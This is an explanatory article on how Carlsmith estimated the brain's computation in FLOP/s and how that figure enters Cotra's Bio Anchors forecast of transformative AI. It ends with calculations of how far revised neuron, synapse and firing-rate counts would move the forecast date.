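| Seven-layer artificial network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe how a neuron's channels open and close to produce a spike. "One compartment" means the model ignores the cell's shape and gives it a single voltage. Carlsmith thinks even this is more detail than a computer needs to match the brain's abilities, so he uses 10^17 as his upper figure for firing decisions. He considers Izhikevich's model a decent default.

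This is the only part of the main estimate that uses the neuron count directly. The Hodgkin-Huxley model requires 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons and 1.03 × 10^17 for 86 billion, both of which round to 10^17.

### Branching dendrites

Dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body, though all the simpler models treat them as wires. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than their sum, and branches can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, these dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

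Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that dendrites add little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites adds the inputs and applies one nonlinear step, a rule whose output isn't proportional to its input. If each addition takes one FLOP and the nonlinear step takes ten, the total is 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, and the cell body combines the ten results, which brings the total to only 1,120. A branching tree can't have more branch points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would raise the total by a factor of about 11.

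Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument, which compares the dendrites with a model that processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. At 1 Hz, those inputs deliver only one spike per millisecond on average, which takes one FLOP in Carlsmith's main estimate. If 100 branches each need a calculation every millisecond, the compute required rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000. So the tree limits the compute only if a model can skip inactive branches or needs few branches.

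The strongest evidence that simulating a neuron takes many operations per second comes from a 2020 manuscript by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith examines at length. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This network predicted spike timing very accurately and explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

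For each simulated millisecond, the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million. Counting each step as two FLOPs gives about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Multiplying by 100 billion neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, about two million times Carlsmith's median.

Beniaguev and colleagues also traced the difficulty of imitating the neuron to its NMDA receptors. When they removed the effects of these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. NMDA receptors open or close depending on the voltage around them as well as on the arriving chemical, so one input can change the effect of another.

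Carlsmith calls the result suggestive but doesn't rely on it. The work was new and unpublished at the time, and he knew of no similar work. Beniaguev and colleagues thought it likely that a smaller network could do as well. They also required the network to reproduce individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and the brain may not need that precision. And a large network's success in predicting a neuron doesn't mean that the neuron can do everything the network can, a point Carlsmith illustrates by comparing the network to a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane.

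Other attempts needed much less. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues imitated a detailed model of a similar type of neuron with a two-layer network that explained 94 percent of the variance, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. But imitating one simulation with another can't show how well either matches a living cell. Researchers can't yet record all the inputs to a neuron's dendrites at once, so they don't know which patterns of input a model has to handle. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the more direct test of training a real neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

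Multiplying by 100 billion is also a problem because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which have about four main inputs each and don't need a network built to imitate a large cortical cell with more than a thousand. If only cortical neurons need one, the published counts of 10 to 23 billion give 2 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, four to ten times less than the original total. That is still very high, and it assumes that every cortical neuron is as complicated as a large one in layer 5. The twofold disagreement over the number of cortical neurons produces a twofold difference in this estimate, while the revision of the whole-brain count has almost no effect on it.

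### Learning, glia and other signals

The brain changes as it works, and Carlsmith wants a computer to match its ability to learn new skills. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so he compares how much computation several candidate methods would need. In a common family of models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse stores several values that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

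Slow changes in the brain should take fewer FLOPs to model. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks, a very low rate compared with trillions of spikes a second. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike is enough for learning too, but he considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are many more channels than synapses, so modeling those adjustments would take more FLOPs.

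Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. Carlsmith expects these signals to add little to the compute estimate, because most are slower than spikes and they often reach whole groups of cells at once. Releasing a single packet of one type of signalling molecule may take about 400 spikes. Direct electrical connections between neurons could matter more, because a model might have to update them every millisecond. In that case, they would need to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to require less compute than those synapses do.

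The revised count of glia does matter. Some glia respond to synapses and influence nearby neurons, so they may take part in the brain's computation. Carlsmith reasons that even if modeling a glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, including the relevant glia would less than double the total, because the brain has only about one glial cell per neuron. By the same reasoning, at the old textbook ratio of ten to one, glia could have raised the total as much as elevenfold. The correction reduced the computation glia might add by up to an order of magnitude, a far larger change than the revised neuron count made. Glia also use much less energy than neurons, which is another reason to doubt that they do most of the brain's computation.

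Adding the equal ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning gives 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds back to 10^13 to 10^17. The three ranges match because he started with one FLOP per spike and checked how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover, so their agreement is not independent support for the result.

### Bits per synapse

Researchers also try to measure how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that each synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so 4.7 bits can distinguish about 26 strengths. Other estimates that Carlsmith collects range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits, and some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths.

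This affects how much memory a computer needs. Storing 4.7 bits for each of the 164 trillion synapses in the 2001 count of the neocortex would take about 96 terabytes, and storing one bit each would take about 20. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would take more. One published scheme used 72 bits per synapse, with a 36-bit label for each of the two neurons. A 36-bit label can distinguish only 69 billion neurons, so a count of either 86 billion or 100 billion needs 37 bits. In one large brain simulation, Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

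The number of FLOPs doesn't depend on the precision of synaptic weights, because adding a weight to a voltage is one operation whether the weight has two possible values or 26. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for the brain, which would allow smaller and cheaper circuits. If a later measurement revised the estimate of 4.7 bits per weight to 4 or 6, the memory requirement would change in proportion, but the weights would still fit in 8 bits and the FLOP/s estimate would stay the same.

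### Scaling up from vision

Other methods avoid counting the brain's synapses and spikes. Moravec, for example, scaled up from the retina. His figure of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina works out to 1,000 for each of its million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve.

Newer models of the retina, designed to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, need far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Predicting a single cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, but most of that goes to processing the image, which many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, the requirement falls to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different network and recordings from primates, and Carlsmith estimates that their approach would need about 10^14 FLOP/s for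 a whole retina. These two totals are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's.

The next step is to scale up from the retina to the brain, and the factor depends on the quantity that the forecaster compares:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Energy use | 4,000 times |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times |

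Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up the newer networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Scaling by mass requires no cell count, but it isn't much more certain, because Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar took it to weigh 0.4. That twentyfold difference affects the estimate more than any dispute about the number of neurons in the brain.

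Carlsmith treats the high estimates as only weak evidence. The salamander model uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process images of 50 by 50 pixels. A network that recognizes objects in much larger colour images needs about half as much when it handles ten images a second, even though it must detect edges and much else. The retina models may therefore use more computation than the retina's job requires. But the retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and sends few signals backward, so scaling up from it could also underestimate the whole brain's computation.

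Carlsmith tries a similar calculation with that object-recognition network, EfficientNet-B2, which classifies photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test. People can recognize about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he has to guess how much of the visual cortex is used to recognize objects, and how much more computation the network would need to be as reliable as a person on unfamiliar images. He calls these guesses "very made-up" and compares making them to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. They give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

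Uncertainty about the neuron count matters more here than in the main estimate. Carlsmith uses a range of 300 million to 3 billion neurons for the primary visual cortex, because a 1995 figure for humans is hard to reconcile with newer counts in chimpanzees. This range adds a tenfold uncertainty to the estimate for the brain.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a limit that doesn't depend on any cell count. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which rises with temperature:

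**minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP combines two numbers into one and so erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, 20 watts would allow at most about 10^21 FLOP/s, which matches the threshold in Carlsmith's "less than 10 percent" estimate. Existing multiplier designs erase far more, about 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

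This isn't a strict upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. In principle, a system can compute without erasing much by keeping enough information to run each step backward. The brain might also do something that uses little energy but takes many operations to imitate with ordinary arithmetic.

Several physicists and computer scientists whom Carlsmith consulted still thought the real requirement was well below the limit, because neurons are far less efficient than the limit allows. Lennie's figure for the energy of one cortical spike is roughly 6 × 10^10 times k × T, enough to erase nearly 100 billion bits at the limit. If 73 trillion spikes pass through cortical synapses each second, as Lennie's revised budget implies, the limit would also allow about 100 million erasures for each one. The limit is therefore useful for ruling out the most extreme estimates, but it can't help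 choose between 10^13 and 10^17.

Two rough estimates in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* start with how fast the brain moves information. Christiano judged that the brain is no better at this than a V100 GPU, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The AI Impacts estimate still depends on synapse counts and firing rates. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate, and they differ by a factor of at least 100.

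### The level of detail

How much detail a computer has to copy is far more uncertain than any cell count. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, a span of 28 orders of magnitude, while measured synapse totals vary by less than one.

Part of the gap between Sandberg and Bostrom's figures and Carlsmith's comes from how often they count each synapse's computation. They estimate 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, though Carlsmith notes that the method they use elsewhere would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 time steps per second). If the model did those 10 FLOPs only when a spike arrived, at 1 Hz, it would need 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from updating each synapse 1,000 times a second rather than once, since the number of synapses and the FLOPs per update are the same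 in both calculations.

The right level of detail could also be coarser than single neurons. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same signal. A computer doesn't need that redundancy. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith finds the arguments for budgets below his range more convincing than those for budgets above it, though he didn't have time to investigate the redundancy argument properly.

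He also tries the mechanistic method on a machine whose capacity he already knows. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its capacity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip can actually perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high, even though the transistor count and clock speed are accurate.

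## Where the brain figure enters the Bio Anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts the year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described this as a single trained system, something like the language model GPT-3 but general enough that many copies running everywhere would amount to transformative AI.

She starts with the number of FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. That requirement falls each year as algorithms improve. Meanwhile chips get cheaper and companies spend more, so a developer can buy more computation. Training becomes affordable when:

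**dollars spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ gains from algorithmic progress**

The brain figure affects only the 2020 requirement. Cotra estimates that requirement with six biological anchors, each comparing machine training with biology in a different way. Some summaries, including *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), count four because they treat three closely related anchors as one. The six medians range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and changing the brain figure moves some of them much more than others.

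### From the brain's FLOP/s to a machine's

Cotra defines the brain's FLOP/s with a thought experiment in which evolution runs again, but every animal has simple arithmetic units in place of neurons. The figure is the number of operations per second the units would have to perform for roughly human-level intelligence to appear in a similar time.

Cotra relies heavily on Carlsmith's study, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. But to give a probability for each year, she also needed a probability for each possible brain figure. She chose a distribution with a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a long tail of higher values. This distribution is her own judgment, since no formula derives it from Carlsmith's range.

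She then had to decide whether a machine would need more computation than a brain to do the same work. She measured the machine's needs in FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. When reading, a person processes three or four words per second, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds in one ordinary second.

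Paul Christiano had found that human technologies typically used one to three orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts, which suggests that machines would be much less efficient than brains. But a transformative model wouldn't need every ability that evolution gave people, and Cotra guessed that this would narrow the gap by about one order of magnitude. Existing systems also compared reasonably well with animals. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee.

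Cotra settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude, which puts the median for a transformative model at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She also widened the distribution by two orders of magnitude (in standard deviation) because she was very unsure of the comparison. The spread in her estimate of the compute needed to run the model therefore reflects doubts about machine learning as well as the brain.

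### The neural-network anchors

Three of the anchors assume that a transformative model would resemble the neural networks of 2020, scaled up. Cotra calculates their training requirement by multiplying three numbers:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

The number of examples depends on the model's size. A network has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a network with more parameters needs more examples:

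**number of examples = K × parameters^0.8**

K is a constant fitted to existing systems. With an exponent of 0.8, ten times as many parameters require about 6.3 times as many examples.

Cotra calculates a model's parameter count from the FLOP it uses. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per run. She expects a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second, partly because people speak and react at about that pace and partly because Carlsmith estimates that synapses receive 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. She settles on roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second has about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

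The brain figure enters the calculation twice. If it rises tenfold, each subjective second of training takes ten times as much computation. The model also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 6.3 times as many examples. The training requirement therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to two. The exponent relating examples to parameters, 0.8 in this calculation, is uncertain, because the studies she drew on gave values from 0.37 to 1.39. Across that range, a tenfold rise in the brain figure would multiply the requirement by between 23 and 245.

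The figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters falls within the range of 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 synapses that current measurements support, but Cotra didn't get it from a synapse count. If parameters correspond to synapses, a higher firing rate should make the model run more often, not make it larger. But in Cotra's calculation, doubling the firing rate also doubles the number of parameters, so it raises the training requirement as much as doubling the number of synapses would.

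Cotra calls the remaining factor, subjective seconds per example, the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This may be a second or so when the model is learning to predict the next word of a text, and months when it is learning to run a research project.

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years, which points to a long horizon. But a lot of valuable work comes in short pieces, such as customer calls or lines of code, and a human reviewer can reward a promising step without waiting years for the outcome.

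A model would probably need to learn over a mixture of horizons. In one simple version, a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The overall horizon is 4.4 years if the fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. The training requirement is proportional to the horizon, so using 0.2 instead of 0.8 multiplies it by about 150,000. By comparison, measured synapse totals for the human brain differ by a factor of about five.

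Cotra splits the horizons into three ranges and makes each a separate anchor. The short range runs from one second to 1,000 seconds, the medium range from 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and the long range from a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). In one place she starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, because she also says that each range spans three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI starts the long range at a million seconds.

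A calculation for the medium anchor shows how the pieces fit together. The median horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. In an example elsewhere in the report, Cotra sets K at 1,700, which would give a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters about 6.5 × 10^14 examples:

**10^16 FLOP × 32,000 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 examples = 2 × 10^35 FLOP**

Cotra's published median is lower, at 3 × 10^34. She multiplied whole distributions, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

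For the short and long anchors, she gives medians of about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, while Epoch AI gives 10^32 and 10^37. Both pairs are probably rounded. Successive median horizons are a factor of 1,000 apart, so the training requirements should be too, and values near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37 would be consistent with both pairs.

### The genome anchor

Evolution selected among genomes, which are far smaller than the brains they help to build, rather than specifying each synapse separately. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumes that researchers could do something similar and gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The model still runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and its horizon is between one and 32 years, in line with the length of a generation. The median requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

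The genome fixes the number of parameters, so the brain figure enters this calculation only once. A tenfold change in that figure changes the requirement tenfold.

Cotra is sceptical of this anchor. She estimates that a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could be trained to pick up an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. Training an ordinary network to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it isn't surprising that nobody had done it. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the genome set the number of parameters and examples, the same training would have cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have succeeded already.

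### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, a figure she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason is that machines learn from far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a basic grasp of faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to learn. Steven Byrnes objects in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that part of the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice.

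The multiplication gives a median of 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then adjusts her estimates because nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, although a run of AlphaStar's size cost only about $1 million. She rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28. It removes about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's probability and hardly affects the others.

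Before that adjustment, the lifetime requirement is directly proportional to the brain's FLOP/s. After it, a lower brain figure would reduce the median by slightly less than proportionally, because more of the distribution would fall in the range that Cotra has ruled out.

Cotra also uses the same brain figure for all 32 years, although older children probably have more synapses than adults. Correcting for this would raise the total a little, but the multiplier of 1,000 adds much more uncertainty.

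### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the brains of all the animals that have lived since the first neurons appeared:

**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

The 10^4 FLOP per second is Cotra's estimate for a nematode worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so her estimate comes to a little over one FLOP per second per synapse.

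Nematodes dominate the sum because there are so many of them. Estimates of the number alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22. If there are 10^21, their nervous systems together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, together perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of the past 600 million years, while very small animals have probably been about as numerous as they are today for the whole period. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode.

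The human brain figure therefore doesn't affect the result, which would still be 10^41 FLOP if the brain turned out to perform 10^14 or 10^16 FLOP/s. The relevant synapse count is the worm's, which is known far more precisely than the number of worms. A new estimate of operations per spike could still affect the result, because it might apply to worms as well as people.

Cotra leaves the median at 10^41 even though she expects researchers could improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations or clearer tests of ability. She also suspects she has left things out, such as the cells that came before true neurons, and describes keeping the figure unchanged as "an easy fudge" to make up for these omissions.

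*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reproduces Cotra's 10^41 FLOP from the same three numbers, though some discussions of the forecast give 10^43. It also collects criticisms of the figure, including the objection that repeating evolution would mean simulating the environment as well as the brains. One estimate adds around 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP for this, which is negligible compared with 10^41. Another, based on simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, comes to 10^60.

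Ahuja and Schmidt prefer to start from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. They convert it to FLOP at the human brain's rate of FLOP per joule and get an upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. Their method would make the brain figure matter again, since the limit is proportional to the FLOP/s estimated for a 20-watt brain.

### The weights

Cotra gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it best describes the least computation that would have been enough in 2020.

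| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher human brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | slightly less than 10 times |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10^31 | 20% | about 63 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | about 63 times |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10^38 | 15% | about 63 times |
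| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | none |
| None of these is enough | | 10% | none |

Epoch AI swaps two of the weights, giving the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent. The table follows Cotra's report, where the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 35 percent, which is correct only if the short horizon gets 20 percent.

Cotra considers the long-horizon anchor the natural starting point for someone who makes no optimistic assumptions. She gives the medium horizon more weight because she expects that human feedback and the transfer of skills from short tasks to long ones will shorten the training a model needs. She admits that someone with different intuitions could choose different weights.

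The training compute requirement rises more than proportionally with the human brain figure in anchors that carry 65 percent of the weight, and roughly in proportion in anchors that carry another 15 percent. None of these anchors uses the count of 86 billion neurons as an input. A revised synapse count or firing rate would change the requirement only if it led Cotra to change her median of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

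### From a requirement to a date

Researchers at OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because nobody can measure progress towards one directly. She assumed that the computation needed to train one would halve about every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her forecast.

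She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, and eventually to reach a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output.

These assumptions determine how much compute a developer can buy. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. This rises to 4 × 10^17 by 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2040 a dollar buys 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30. If algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years from 2025, that is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. Forecasters call this combined quantity effective compute. In 2040 it is above the median for the short-horizon anchor but almost 200 times below the median for the medium-horizon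 one.

Cotra repeats the comparison for every year up to 2100. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution of compute requirements that a developer could afford to meet by then. According to Epoch AI, this gives about 8 percent before 2030, 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability can't exceed 90 percent this century, because Cotra assumes that transformative AI won't arrive before 2100 if none of the anchors is enough.

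The median of 2052 is the date when the computation becomes affordable. Transformative AI could come later, if developers lack suitable data or governments restrict the work. It could also come sooner, if somebody finds a cheaper method than training one large model. Cotra judged that these possibilities roughly cancel out and put her overall median at 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

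The forecast date can change a great deal even if the brain figure stays the same. Hadshar put forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, without changing the training requirements. The median forecasts of the superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, moved the model's date to about 2090. Most of the delay came from slower growth in spending, which the superforecasters expected to double only every 8.4 years, and from a slower fall in computing prices.

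Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps Cotra's approach to training requirements but changes how quickly developers can meet them. In the model, AI gradually takes over research on algorithms and chips, so effective compute grows faster as the systems improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes it as an updated Bio Anchors that allows for this recursive self-improvement. An error in the brain figure still carries over into the training requirement, but it may shift the forecast date less, because developers gain each further order of magnitude of effective compute sooner once growth has sped up.

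## How far a revised count moves the forecast date

A revised brain figure changes how much training compute developers must reach, so it moves the forecast date by however long growth in effective compute takes to cover the difference:

**years of shift = orders of magnitude of revision × scaling exponent ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)**

The scaling exponent is how many orders of magnitude the training requirement rises for each order of magnitude increase in the brain figure. It is 1 for Cotra's lifetime and genome anchors and about 1.8 for the three neural-network anchors. The last term is how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows in a year.

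According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured pace is 10.7-fold. Effective compute takes 1.8 years to grow by one order of magnitude at the expected pace and just under one year at the measured pace.

Revising the count from 100 billion neurons to 86 billion shifts the forecast date by about six weeks, assuming direct scaling and growth of 3.6 times a year. The base-10 logarithm of 100 ÷ 86 is 0.066, so the shift is 0.066 × 1 ÷ 0.56, or 0.12 years. With the steeper exponent of 1.8, the shift is about eleven weeks.

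The table applies the same formula to the other disputed figures, changing only one input in each row. These are original calculations, not results that Cotra or her critics published.

| Revision | Orders of magnitude | 3.6× growth, direct | 3.6× growth, steeper | 10.7× growth, direct | 10.7× growth, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 100 to 86 billion | 0.07 | 1.4 months | 2.5 months | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
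| Neurons, 86 to 67 billion | 0.11 | 2.3 months | 4.2 months | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Cortical neurons, 10.2 to 23 billion | 0.35 | 7.6 months | 13.7 months | 4.1 months | 7.4 months |
| Synapses × 10 | 1 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Firing rate × 10 | 1 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Operations per spike × 100 | 2 | 3.6 years | 6.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
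| Dendrite-based estimate, 10^15 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 6.3 | 11.3 years | 20.4 years | 6.1 years | 11.0 years |

The first two revisions lower the brain figure and make the forecast date earlier, while the others make it later. The steeper exponent is uncertain. It ranges from about 1.4 to 2.4 across the values Cotra found for how examples scale with parameters, so a tenfold rise in synapses could delay the date by 2.5 to 4.3 years at the slower growth rate.

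### When a neuron revision changes nothing

The shifts in the neuron rows apply to a forecaster who multiplies the neuron count by a fixed number of synapses per neuron. The shift is zero for a forecaster who calculates the synapse total from density and volume, or takes it from the literature as Carlsmith did. Cotra's median of 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't depend on the neuron count either, so the revision to 86 billion didn't change her forecast date.

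Even for a forecaster who does multiply, the table overstates the effect of going from 86 to 67 billion neurons. Most of that gap seems to lie in the cerebellum, whose granule cells have few synapses. If the 19 billion missing neurons are all granule cells, with four inputs each and a proportional share of the roughly 6 trillion synapses on Purkinje cells, the brain's synapse count falls by about 1.7 trillion. That is 1 percent of the 164 trillion in the neocortex. At growth of 3.6 times a year, it moves the forecast date by three days with direct scaling and five with steeper scaling.

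A revised synapse count can also leave a rounded estimate unchanged. In her 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained the central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s as roughly one operation per synapse per second. Taken literally, that requires 10^15 synapses, but current measurements support 10^14 to 5 × 10^14. Changing only the count would lower the brain figure by 0.3 to 1 order of magnitude and bring the forecast date forward by 1 to 3.2 years, assuming steeper scaling and the slower growth rate. But Cotra also allowed one to ten operations each time a synapse fires, so someone could accept the lower count, choose a higher value in that range and still get 10^15.

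### Which input the uncertainty comes from

Carlsmith gets a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by multiplying the low ends of three ranges for the bottom figure and the high ends for the top. The synapse count spans one order of magnitude, the firing rate one and the operations per spike two, so the result spans four.

That is too wide if the errors are independent. Suppose Carlsmith is equally confident in each range, and the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The variance of each input is then proportional to the square of its range, and the variances add:

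**combined range = √(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude**

The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute one sixth of the variance, and operations per spike contribute the remaining two thirds. The combined range runs from about 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The extremes don't belong in the product's range because the three inputs are unlikely to reach them together. If each input has an independent 10 percent chance of falling below its range, all three do so only once in a thousand times. If 80 percent is the right confidence for each input, then 10^13 to 10^17 covers the product with about 96 percent confidence.

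Four orders of magnitude would be the right width at the original level of confidence if the three errors always went in the same direction. That could happen if one bias affected every input, for example if a cautious forecaster raised each of them to be safe. Four orders would also be right if the ranges were firm limits and the forecaster wanted the lowest and highest possible products.

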